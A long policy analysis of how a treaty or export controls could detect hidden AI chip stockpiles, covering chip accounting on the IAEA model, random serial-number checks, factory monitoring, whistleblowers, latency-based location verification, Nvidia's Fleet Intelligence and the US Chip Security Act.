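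In August 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave announced a contract to rent out Nvidia A100s into 2029. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* attributes the chips' continued value partly to a shortage of power for new data centres. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, dismissed the idea that chips are useless after three years (박, 2026, *‘2~3년이면 끝’이라던 GPU…6년 된 엔비디아 A100, 2029년까지 돈 번다*). Older chips can run models that answer users' questions while newer ones are used to train the largest models. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand for models anyone can download helps keep older chips in use.

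Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, accepts that old chips still work but argues that this doesn't settle the accounting question. An old chip can run, and even make money, when a new one could do the same work much more cheaply. Rental prices during a shortage are also weak evidence of what a chip will earn once supply catches up.

For a hidden stockpile, evidence that old chips still work matters more than how companies account for them. A company may scrap a working A100 because a newer chip would earn more in the same space, but a state that cannot get newer chips does not have that option. Running 500,000 H100s all year at $0.40 an hour each would cost about $1.75 billion, a tenth of their $17.5 billion purchase price. A government that thought the project vital to its security could keep paying that amount long after a cloud company would have stopped.

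### Advantage in a growing or frozen world

A stockpile can lose its military or political value while every chip still works. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing at this pace, the world's total stock will eventually grow at about the same rate.

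Suppose a state hides 1% of the world's computing power and never adds to it. This is its share if no chips break:

| Years after hiding | World stock grows 2.5-fold a year | World stock doubles each year | Production frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 0.13% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 1% |

With 2.5-fold annual growth, the state's share falls by 60% a year, as if it were losing 60% of its chips each year. Breakage has little effect by comparison. Even if 9% of the chips failed each year, the share after three years would be 0.05% instead of 0.06%.

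If a treaty stopped chip production, the state's share would barely change, because the monitored chips would age as well. The hidden chips might fail faster without the manufacturer's help. If 3% of them failed each year, compared with 0.8% of the monitored chips, the state's share would fall from 1% to 0.8% over ten years.

Meanwhile, better algorithms would let each hidden chip do more. If algorithms improve by a factor *a* each year, the stockpile's effective size after *t* years is:

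N₀ × [(1 − f) × a]^t

Here "effective size" means the number of chips needed to do the same work with the software available at the start. If 9% of the chips break each year, algorithms have to improve by only 10% a year to make up for the loss. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year. At that rate, the 312,000 chips left after five years would have an effective size of 76 million. A treaty that restricted research would presumably slow algorithmic progress a great deal, but the stockpile's effective size would shrink only if the treaty stopped almost all progress. Scher and Thiergart count algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verifying an AI agreement.

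Monitored chips would benefit from published algorithms too, so a state with hidden chips would not gain on its rivals unless it kept some discoveries to itself. But a treaty that halts advanced AI would forbid training stronger models on monitored chips. The hidden chips could then become dangerous even if they were outnumbered, because better algorithms could let the state use them to train a model that the treaty was meant to prevent.

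Plan A falls between the two cases, since monitored companies would keep adding chips for several years before pausing. If the world's computing power doubled every year, a stockpile that made up 0.25% of it in 2029 would make up 0.125% in 2030 and about 0.004% in 2035. A pause in 2035 would therefore leave the cheating state much further behind than one in 2030, unless it had hidden newer chips in the meantime.

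## What chip accounting could catch

Chip accounting means comparing the records of chips made, sold, moved and scrapped with the chips inspectors can find. A hidden chip leaves a gap, because some company made it and nobody can show where it is now. No international body does this accounting for AI chips. The closest model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has tracked civilian uranium and plutonium for more than fifty years.

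### The accounting formula and its error

Countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons report how much nuclear material they have at each site, and IAEA inspectors compare the reports with what they find there. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for*, a glossary entry, gives the formula, which in words is:

unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − stock found

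The same calculation works for chips. Suppose a country starts the year with 1,000,000 chips, receives 400,000, exports 60,000 and destroys 20,000 under supervision. It should then have 1,320,000. If inspectors find only 1,290,000, 30,000 are unaccounted for.

Chips missing from the accounts may be running in a bunker, but a clerk may also have entered a delivery twice, or a company may have thrown away broken chips without telling anyone. Nuclear plants that handle powders and liquids almost never find a gap of exactly zero between their records and their measured stock, because some material sticks to the pipes and no instrument is perfect. The IAEA expects a standard error of 0.2% at uranium enrichment plants, 0.5% at plants that make plutonium fuel and 1% at plants that reprocess plutonium. If nothing has been stolen, the gap should fall within two standard errors of zero about 95% of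 the time. A gap that small is therefore not evidence of theft, but it doesn't rule theft out, since a counting error in one direction can cancel a theft in the other.

Suppose inspectors could count the world's 22 million or so H100-equivalents as accurately as a plutonium fuel plant counts its stock. A standard error of 0.5% is 110,000 H100-equivalents. If inspectors investigated only gaps of more than two standard errors, or 220,000, they would notice missing chips this often:

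| H100-equivalents missing | Chance that the measured gap exceeds 220,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| 100,000 | 14% |
| 200,000 | 43% |
| 300,000 | 77% |
| 400,000 | 95% |

A state that hid 200,000 chips would escape notice more than half the time, and one that hid 300,000 would escape about a quarter of the time. Inspectors could instead investigate every gap above 110,000, but they would then investigate about one in six honest accounts. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* describes the same difficulty in nuclear plants, where a loss is hard to detect if it is small compared with the usual scatter of the results.

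The problem gets worse as the world's stock grows. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the stock is 200 million H100-equivalents, so a standard error of half a per cent would be a million, twice the size of China's covert project. Half a per cent is also optimistic for chips, since Epoch AI's correction for Oracle alone was about nine times the error of 110,000 assumed here.

Separate accounts for each country would be more precise than a world total. An error of 0.5% on the 1.8 million H100-equivalents in China at the end of 2025 is only 9,000. But a national account depends on the country's import and export records, which smugglers falsify. The world total avoids this problem because a smuggled chip still counts as made but not found.

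### Checking chips by serial number

The IAEA applies a stricter standard to sealed items that inspectors can count one by one. The count should match the records exactly, and any difference is a problem to investigate. Inspectors identify assemblies of nuclear fuel rods by serial number, according to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023).

Chips can also be counted. The world total is uncertain because analysts have to estimate it from sales figures and similar evidence, and registering every chip would remove most of this error. Inspectors would then look for particular serial numbers and could question each chip's last known owner.

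The most detailed proposal for such a register is MIRI's draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Each country would list the location, type and serial number of the chips in every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. It would update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

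Inspectors would not have to look at every chip on the list. If a share *m* of the listed chips is missing and inspectors check *n* entries at random, the probability of finding at least one gap is:

P = 1 − (1 − m)^n

If 1% are missing, each check has a 99% chance of finding the chip in its place. The chance that 300 checks in a row all do so is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so inspectors have a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. Smaller gaps need many more checks:

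| Share of listed chips missing | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,300 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 0.01% | 23,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |

The number of checks inspectors need depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the length of the list. Three hundred checks give a 95% chance of noticing that 1% of the chips are missing, whether the list has 100,000 chips or 22 million. But 1% of 22 million is 220,000 chips, and inspectors would probably want to catch a much smaller theft. To have the same chance of noticing that 10,000 chips were missing from the longer list, they would need about 6,600 checks.

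*Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* explains that, in nuclear inspections, the detection probability is the chance of finding at least one faulty item when enough material to matter for a weapon is missing. Inspectors aim for 90% for the most sensitive materials. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent number of chips. Baker assumes that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year, and supposes a world with 2.5 billion chips, far more than exist. Inspectors would then need between 58,000 and 580,000 checks a year for a 90% chance of detection. By Baker's rough estimate, the IAEA already examines about 140,000 items a year, and it spent around $150 million on verification in 2022. The cost of checking chips is therefore unlikely to prevent an agreement.

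#### What the sampling formula assumes

The formula works only if inspectors choose the chips at random and reach them before the owner can react. An owner who knew which sites inspectors would visit could keep those sites complete and take chips from the others. An owner could also claim that a chip selected for inspection had just left the data centre. Baker suggests making data centres keep each chip for a minimum period after it arrives, which would rule out this excuse in some cases.

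The serial numbers also have to be genuine. A training document from Oak Ridge National Laboratory matches types of inspection to the tricks they can expose. A count shows that an item is missing, and an inventory by serial number shows which one. Inspectors usually have to measure something, such as weight, to catch a substitute. The alleged dummy servers in the Super Micro case could have passed the first two checks.

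A company could cheat more effectively with working chips than with dummies. If it could change a chip's number within an hour, it would need only a few hundred real chips to pass 300 checks, however many were missing. To prevent this, inspectors would have to rely on an identity inside the chip that the owner cannot rewrite. Scher and Thiergart note that Nvidia's H100 contains a secret key that could serve this purpose, but nobody outside Nvidia knows how well it would withstand an attack by a determined state.

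One missing chip doesn't show that anyone cheated. If honest mistakes left 0.5% of chips listed at the wrong location, inspectors who checked 300 chips would find at least one missing 78% of the time. They would then have to trace each missing chip, which is practical for two or three but much harder for a thousand.

### Chips that were never on the list

Random checks cannot find a chip that its owner never listed, and a state with a secret stockpile would presumably leave it off the list. The IAEA's worst failure had the same cause. Its original inspection agreements covered the nuclear sites that countries declared. Iraq signed one and came close to building a nuclear weapon at secret sites, some next to buildings the inspectors visited. Other governments learned how far Iraq had got only after defeating it in the 1991 Gulf War.

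According to Baker, the negotiators probably assumed that national intelligence agencies would find any secret sites and that few countries could build a complete set of nuclear facilities on their own. The IAEA later negotiated wider rights to look for undeclared sites, and no major violation is known to have gone undetected in the countries that accept them. That record is encouraging, although the public would not know about a violation that a state had successfully hidden.

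Hidden chips would be harder to detect than hidden uranium in one respect, because enriching uranium scatters particles that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth, and chips leave no comparable trace. But it helps inspectors that so few companies make chips. To find chips missing from a state's list, inspectors need a second list that the state does not control, and for foreign chips the manufacturers have one.

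#### Tracing chips already sold

Millions of AI chips were in use by 2024, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central effort to track them. Under MIRI's plan, governments would collect several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors, and compare those records with what owners declare.

Suppose Nvidia's records show that 1,000 chips went to a server maker, which sold 600 to a cloud company and 400 to a trading firm. If the register contains the serial numbers of all 600 but only 50 of the 400, inspectors have 350 chips to ask about. The trading firm might be able to name its customers, but if it was a shell company that closed in 2025, inspectors couldn't trace the missing chips any further. This method also requires complete purchase records, and Nvidia's first count of Megaspeed's purchases was 50,000 chips too low.

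Scher and colleagues argue that even classified government projects will probably have bought their chips through a traceable channel at some point. They also accept that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and propose watching dealers and repair shops to find chips that are no longer tracked. The workshops in Shenzhen that fix banned Nvidia chips would be an obvious place to start, because they see serial numbers years after the sale.

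Under the plan, governments would register clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Since a small number of sites hold most of the world's chips, inspectors would cover most of the computing power quickly. According to an appendix, the smallest clusters would take two years, although the treaty text allows only 120 days for everything. Two years is probably more realistic, but it would give a cheating state time to split a large cluster into pieces that inspectors would reach last. The draft forbids splitting clusters this way, but inspectors would have to detect it.

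The register would never include chips in clusters too small to require registration. Scher and colleagues don't expect many such chips and ask governments only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor their sale. But if these clusters held 1% of a world stock of 22 million H100-equivalents, 220,000 would be lawfully missing from the register. A state with a secret stockpile of that size could claim that its chips were scattered among laboratories and small businesses. Registering every AI chip, even single ones, would remove this excuse but require a great deal of paperwork.

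Gaming cards raise the same problem. The draft counts any hardware that people can effectively use for AI, whatever use its maker markets it for, and 54 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each would exceed its memory limit for a cluster. The rule covers a warehouse full of gaming cards but doesn't help inspectors find one. No government has a list of who owns gaming cards, and making one would mean registering millions of households.

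Better records are unlikely to narrow MIRI's wide range for how many chips sold before a treaty would escape, because the missing information is mostly about who received those chips years ago.

### Low yields, scrap and false breakdowns

New chips are easier to track, because inspectors can register them at the factory. But the number of working chips from each silicon wafer varies, because some dies are faulty and more chips fail when a packaging plant joins the dies to their memory. A manufacturer could therefore hide good chips by reporting them as failures.

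If a plant assembled a million of Huawei's 910Cs and reported that 70% survived packaging when the usual 75% or so did, it would have about 50,000 unreported working chips. A drop of five percentage points would not look suspicious by itself, since yields vary with the product and the plant's experience. Nuclear accountants have the same trouble with leftover material. The IAEA expects an error of 4% for stores of scrap and 25% for stores of waste, far above its figures for the plants that produce them.

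Inspectors could use memory to check the plant's reports. The 50,000 hidden chips would contain 400,000 memory stacks, at eight per chip. The plant would have to report those stacks as scrap too, and inspectors could ask to see the failed chips with the stacks still attached. If another company in another country made the memory, the plant would find it much harder to falsify that company's sales records.

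Owners could use the same trick later by reporting working chips as broken. Published failure rates vary so widely that a data centre reporting 3% a year when the true figure was 2% would attract little attention. Across 1.8 million H100-equivalents, the extra percentage point would be 18,000 a year.

Scher and colleagues would count every broken chip as working until inspectors had watched its destruction and certified it. The draft also forbids selling parts from dead chips without permission, and governments might buy broken chips to prevent their repair. This is probably the draft's best answer to any of the weak points, because an owner could no longer remove a chip from the register just by filling in a form. Inspectors would still need to confirm that the chip being destroyed was the one on the certificate.

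As a cheaper alternative, Baker suggests storing old chips under supervision until they are obsolete. That would work if chips kept improving. Under a treaty that froze production, a ten-year-old chip might be about as good as any other available, so the store would have to be guarded indefinitely.

### Watching the factories, including China's

Tracking new chips depends on there being few factories to watch. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that make cutting-edge chips. MIRI's draft would have inspectors follow each chip from the logic and memory plants through packaging and server assembly to a declared data centre. Any plant the inspectors could not monitor would have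 to stop making AI chips.

There are three ways to make chips in secret, according to Baker, and each calls for different checks:

- A declared factory could make more chips than it reports. Inspectors could put counters on the machines, compare output with purchases of materials, and watch the gates.
- A declared factory could contain undeclared machines. Inspectors could compare the building with its floor plans and search for hidden rooms.
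- A state could build an entire factory in secret. Inspectors would then depend on intelligence agencies, and on knowing where the lithography machines are.

Inspectors have watched factory gates before, under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Each side sent about 30 people to live beside a missile plant in the other's territory, where they checked any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. Chips would be much harder to catch because the die of an AI chip is about the size of a postage stamp, so guards would have to search people as well as lorries. A state that smuggled dies out in pockets would then have to package them somewhere else, with memory it had obtained in secret.

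The more serious difficulty is that the best-known bottlenecks are mostly outside China. American and allied governments can count what TSMC, SK Hynix and ASML produce, but not what is produced by SMIC, which makes Huawei's dies, or CXMT, which is learning to make high-bandwidth memory. Tracking extreme-ultraviolet machines would not help here either, because SMIC prints Huawei's dies with older deep-ultraviolet machines, which China has bought in large numbers. Scher and colleagues mention China's emerging supply chain as a caveat but still call production monitoring "quite feasible".

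That may be right if China lets inspectors into its factories, as the draft would require. Without access, there would be no reliable figure for the additions in the formula. Huawei is expected to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. If foreign governments could estimate that output only to within 10%, they could be off by 150,000 chips in either direction for that year alone. The uncertainty would matter less if the supply of foreign memory continued to limit Huawei's production, and more once CXMT could replace that supply.

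A register of chipmaking machines would help, since there are far fewer machines than chips and each one fills a room. It would have to include machines already sold, because a state could otherwise quietly move them to a secret factory. Two Chinese firms reportedly made a similarly quiet transfer when they passed their unused American equipment to SMIC.

### People who would know

Records of foreign sales and inspections of declared factories could both miss chips that a state made and hid itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of verification. Three use devices in or attached to chips, and three use people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Monitoring devices don't help with chips that nobody has found, but somebody would still have to install and run those chips, so the search for a secret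 stockpile would rely heavily on people.

MIRI's draft would protect anyone who reported hidden chips, including contractors, officials and suppliers. Confidentiality agreements would not bind them, and other countries would offer them and their families asylum and safe passage. Scher and colleagues rate informants as very useful for finding foreign clusters of every size down to 16 H100-equivalents, but satellite imagery loses much of its value below 10,000.

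Baker and colleagues are more cautious about whistleblower programmes. They like that governments could start them without inventing anything, but call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Asylum is also little use to a technician who cannot leave the country. A government could choose staff with families at home, take away their passports and tell them nothing about the other sites.

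Mandatory declarations can make informants more useful. If a state that is hiding chips reports only a national total, an outsider can hardly disprove it. If the state has to report the number at each site, a single employee who knows the true number at one site can expose the lie. Baker gives an example from Syria, which told inspectors it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals. The shipping papers listed the purpose as acid filtration, and Syria had stopped the deliveries after the destruction of a building that the IAEA concluded was very likely a secret reactor.

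### Would the records give away secrets?

A state may refuse to open its records even if it has nothing to hide. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the openness needed to prove compliance seems to make a state less secure, and they call it the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

A rival could learn from a full chip register where a country's chips are, how many its armed forces have and which companies are expanding. Factory monitoring would reveal yields, which chipmakers guard closely because competitors could use them to work out a company's costs. In wartime the register could serve as a list of targets. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that chips gathered in known places are easier to watch and disable if a country breaks the agreement, but a defence ministry might see that as a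 reason not to sign.

The usual reply to concerns about secrecy is that states have already disclosed more dangerous information. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based their nuclear weapons, and nearly all countries have declared their nuclear power plants. Baker describes how negotiators kept the details secret. American and Russian inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but only under a soft cover that hid their design. Hosts escorted the inspectors and examined their equipment. Companies also worried about industrial espionage, but an IAEA report found no substantiated case in which the agency had leaked safeguards information. However, the IAEA was judging its own record, and successful spying could have gone undetected.

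The nuclear precedent is stronger for chips in ordinary data centres than for those in sensitive places. Satellites can already see the largest data centres, so declaring them gives little away, and a chip's serial number doesn't reveal what model it is running. Counting chips could begin sooner than checking what they compute, which is harder. Most of the privacy technology that Baker and colleagues discuss is for checking computations, and much of it does not exist yet. Harack and colleagues think that rules on data centre computations could not be verified today, but could be after about five years of serious work.

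A country could also give inspectors a sealed copy of its register, in which a code stands for each entry, and open only the entries they pick at random. The codes would stop the country from changing the list afterwards. This would keep most locations secret, but it would make tracing harder, because inspectors could not compare a sealed list with Nvidia's sales records.

MIRI's draft treaty requires its technical staff to pass everything they learn, unfiltered, to the US and Chinese governments. This weakens the draft's protections for confidential information, which include a duty on staff to guard it and provisions allowing more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. Sharing everything may reassure each government that nobody is hiding evidence from it, but it would also give the Chinese government confidential information from Taiwanese chipmakers and American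 AI companies.

Military chips are the hardest case, and states have insisted on exceptions before. The 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons let either side suspend almost the entire inspection system while it dispersed its forces in a crisis. Scher and colleagues accept that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want their data centres monitored, and would negotiate special procedures with them. If those procedures amounted to an exemption, the accounting's reliability would depend on how tightly exempt sites were limited. Ten exempt sites with 10,000 H100s each would leave 100,000 chips uninspected, enough to train a model on roughly the scale of the best ones of 2025.

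## Location checks, inspections and enforcement

Even with a chip register, inspectors would have to visit a data centre to learn whether its chips are there. Location verification would let them check remotely, using technical evidence from each chip of roughly where it is. The US Congress may soon tell the Commerce Department to require location verification, or a substitute, for exported AI chips.

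### Limiting a chip's distance by timing its reply

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* compares several methods and finds that the most promising is to time how long a chip takes to answer a message. The message comes from a "landmark", a trusted server at a known place. The basic check has three steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back the result.
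3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against its record for that chip.

The number is random, so the owner cannot prepare the reply in advance. The signature shows that the reply came from something that holds the chip's key.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second. If the round trip takes *T* seconds, the chip can be no further away than:

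d = 300,000 × T / 2

Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds. The chip must then be within 1,500 kilometres. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip isn't in China. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds.

The real distance is usually much shorter than the limit because light moves about a third more slowly in optical fibre, cables don't run in straight lines, and the chip needs time to sign. These delays can make a chip in its declared location look too far away, but they can't make a distant chip look close. The owner of a smuggled chip can easily add delay but can't remove it. If a computer in Malaysia forwarded the message to a chip in Shenzhen, the signal would still have to travel to Shenzhen and back.

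Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median error of about 60 miles for location checks and calls this enough for "near perfect country-level accuracy". That claim is fair for Malaysia but doubtful for northern Vietnam, because half of all errors would exceed 60 miles and Hanoi is less than 100 miles from the Chinese border. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Even at 20 miles, the checks are too coarse to show that a chip has moved to an undeclared building in the same city.

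More landmarks would help. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 could give good accuracy worldwide. They would have to stay out of the chip owner's control, because an owner who moved a landmark to China along with the chips would pass every check.

### Chips that the method cannot locate

Location checks that time a chip's reply work only if the chip is switched on and connected to a network, and its operator allows the reply. They can't locate a chip stored in a warehouse or one in a data centre that its owner has cut off from the internet. They also can't show who is using a chip, so they wouldn't reveal a Chinese company renting one in Malaysia.

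An owner who extracts the key from a chip can defeat the check entirely. A cheap computer in Malaysia could then sign the landmark's messages while the chip ran in Shenzhen. Scher and Thiergart call protecting this key the main security issue for location checks. Smugglers physically have the chips, possibly for years, and a state could have a well-equipped laboratory extract the keys. Extracting the keys from 50,000 chips would be very expensive if each one took days of expert work, but cheap if a software flaw exposed the keys of every chip of that model.

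In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its hardware fingerprint instead of a stored key. They recognised individual chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. The results are promising, but they don't show how well the method would work on millions of chips or against someone trying to imitate a fingerprint.

Location checks would also miss chips sold before the feature existed, though a firmware update could add it to some of them. James Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers that he didn't think this would take Nvidia much work. But someone has to install the update, and the owner of a smuggled H100 has good reason not to. Older chips such as the A100 may lack the necessary security hardware, and foreign governments could check Huawei's chips this way only with Huawei's help.

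### When a chip stops answering

A chip that ought to answer and doesn't is at least worth asking about. How suspicious its silence is depends on how many honest chips are also silent. Suppose a share *d* of the chips has gone to China, all of those are silent, and a share *s* of the remaining chips is silent for innocent reasons. The chance that a given silent chip is in China is then:

P = d / (d + (1 − d) × s)

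| Share of chips diverted | 5% of honest chips silent | 1% silent | 0.1% silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29% | 67% | 95% |
| 0.2% | 4% | 17% | 67% |

On an ordinary day, 5% of legitimately held chips might well miss a location check because they are in storage, under repair or behind a broken connection, so one missed check is weak evidence of diversion. Far fewer should miss every check for three months, so a long absence is much stronger evidence. A fast-growing company with servers still in boxes, as Nvidia says Megaspeed had, would be an exception.

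If a chip had not responded to a location check for, say, 60 days, a sensible rule would require its owner to switch it on or show it to an inspector. The inspector could have the chip sign a random number on the spot, which the alleged dummy servers in the Super Micro case could not have done.

Under a treaty, chips that a state never registered would escape this check too. Some replies would also be worthless if the state had learned to extract keys.

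### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that can do part of this. In December 2025 it announced an optional monitoring service, later named Fleet Intelligence, to help data centres track power use, hot spots and failing parts. Each server runs a small program that sends data to Nvidia's cloud service, which can use signed reports from the chips to confirm the chips' integrity. Fleet Intelligence became generally available in May 2026, free, for Hopper chips (which include the H100) and later generations, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the service estimates location partly from communication delays.

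On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the software for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Customers will be able to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. Earlier that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had described a report that providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to become official partners.

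The requirement is aimed at companies like Megaspeed, but its reach is still small. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. Even if all 100,000 were B200s, they would equal 250,000 H100s, or about 1% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which models it covers, or what happens to a company that refuses.

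It may also miss buyers who are not cloud companies. Prosecutors allege that Shuwei Shao's servers were ordered through a Japanese company to hide the real customer, and a front company like that might not count as a neocloud. A new owner in China could also choose not to run the program. Nvidia would see that the servers had stopped reporting, but that would help only if it followed up.

The security of the reports is less clear. Voltgrid News, citing Tech Times, writes that Nvidia supports signed reports only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, although the service also runs on Hopper. Researchers have demonstrated timed location checks on H100s, which are Hopper chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. H100 hardware therefore seems capable of the check, even if Nvidia's product doesn't use it.

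These demonstrations make it hard to argue that tracking is technically impossible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, told Congress in March 2026 that tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not comment. Even if tracking is feasible, the association could still be right that nobody has tested these checks against a determined state.

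### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory. Republican congressman Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad.

That mechanism doesn't have to involve location verification. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's premises would also qualify, and that the Commerce Department would choose among the options. She objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random or unannounced, so a company could prepare for a visit. The Super Micro indictment lends her objection some support, since the defendants allegedly had time to hire workers and set up dummies. A written declaration from the company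 is also an option, but it would be weaker still because diversion normally begins with a false declaration.

News coverage has left some confusion about how far the bill got. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the committee approved it by voice vote, while the congressional record, as copied in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* (2025), lists a recorded vote of 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, ordering the bill reported to the full House. Both describe a committee vote, and the record lists no later House vote on the bill itself.

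Supporters then turned to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House passed its version on 22 July (Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026)), but in November the Chip Security Act was still only being considered for the Senate version. In The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026), lawmakers and advocates said the scandal over Jensen Huang had made new chip laws more likely. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the defence package. Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Congress had not released the final text by 4 December, and the Act is not yet law.

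### The dispute over backdoors and sales

Nvidia's public position in 2025 was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a device, and a kill switch lets someone else turn the device off. Nvidia was concerned that hackers could exploit any such feature and that customers would stop trusting its chips.

*The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, a group campaigning for the bill, replies that the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". But the passage it quotes says only that the bill must not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This wording answers the claim that Congress is ordering Nvidia to build a kill switch, but it doesn't prohibit one.

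A timed reply also needs much less access than a kill switch. The chip has to sign a number, and the landmark doesn't need to read the owner's data or give the chip any other instruction. New code could contain a flaw that hackers exploit, but data centres already accept firmware updates from Nvidia, and a malicious update could do far more damage than a location check. Nvidia's worry applies more strongly to what comes later. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, verified before the chip could connect. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses combining location checks with "geolocking", which would stop chips from working in prohibited places. Such a system would be much better at stopping smuggling, because a chip that didn't reply would be useless, but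 it would also be hard to distinguish from a kill switch.

Chinese regulators have made the same objection. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, and cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The regulator published no technical evidence, and it may have had another motive, since Beijing wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. Still, Chinese companies have an obvious reason to dislike hardware that sends information to an American company. In July 2026 Beijing also denounced the three chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

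The industry association, which also represents Nvidia's rival AMD, fears that tracking would reduce its members' exports. GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis argued in a letter to congressional leaders that reliable checks would instead speed up licences and open new markets. Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of an NBC report, notes that the three companies develop location technology and would profit from the bill.

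Any lost sales would probably come mainly from third countries. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, and buyers in Malaysia or Brazil already need licences for advanced chips. BIS might approve more licences if these buyers could prove where their chips were. O'Gara and colleagues similarly argue that reliable location checks could reduce the need to extend export controls to more countries. They are less hopeful about relaxing existing controls, which they think might require an extremely high level of confidence.

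### Inspectors, fines and rewards

BIS is small for the job it has to do. Its budget was $191 million a year until Congress raised it to about $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The servers that Company-1 bought in the Super Micro case cost more than ten times that amount. BIS has fewer than 600 staff, who also control exports of aircraft parts, chemicals, machine tools and many other goods.

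Officers from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) check goods abroad by visiting buyers before or after a shipment. They made about 1,500 such visits worldwide in 2023, covering every kind of controlled product. BIS had only about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad at the time, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Visits can also fail because officers are deceived. In December 2025, a Commerce Department officer was allegedly shown relabelled dummies.

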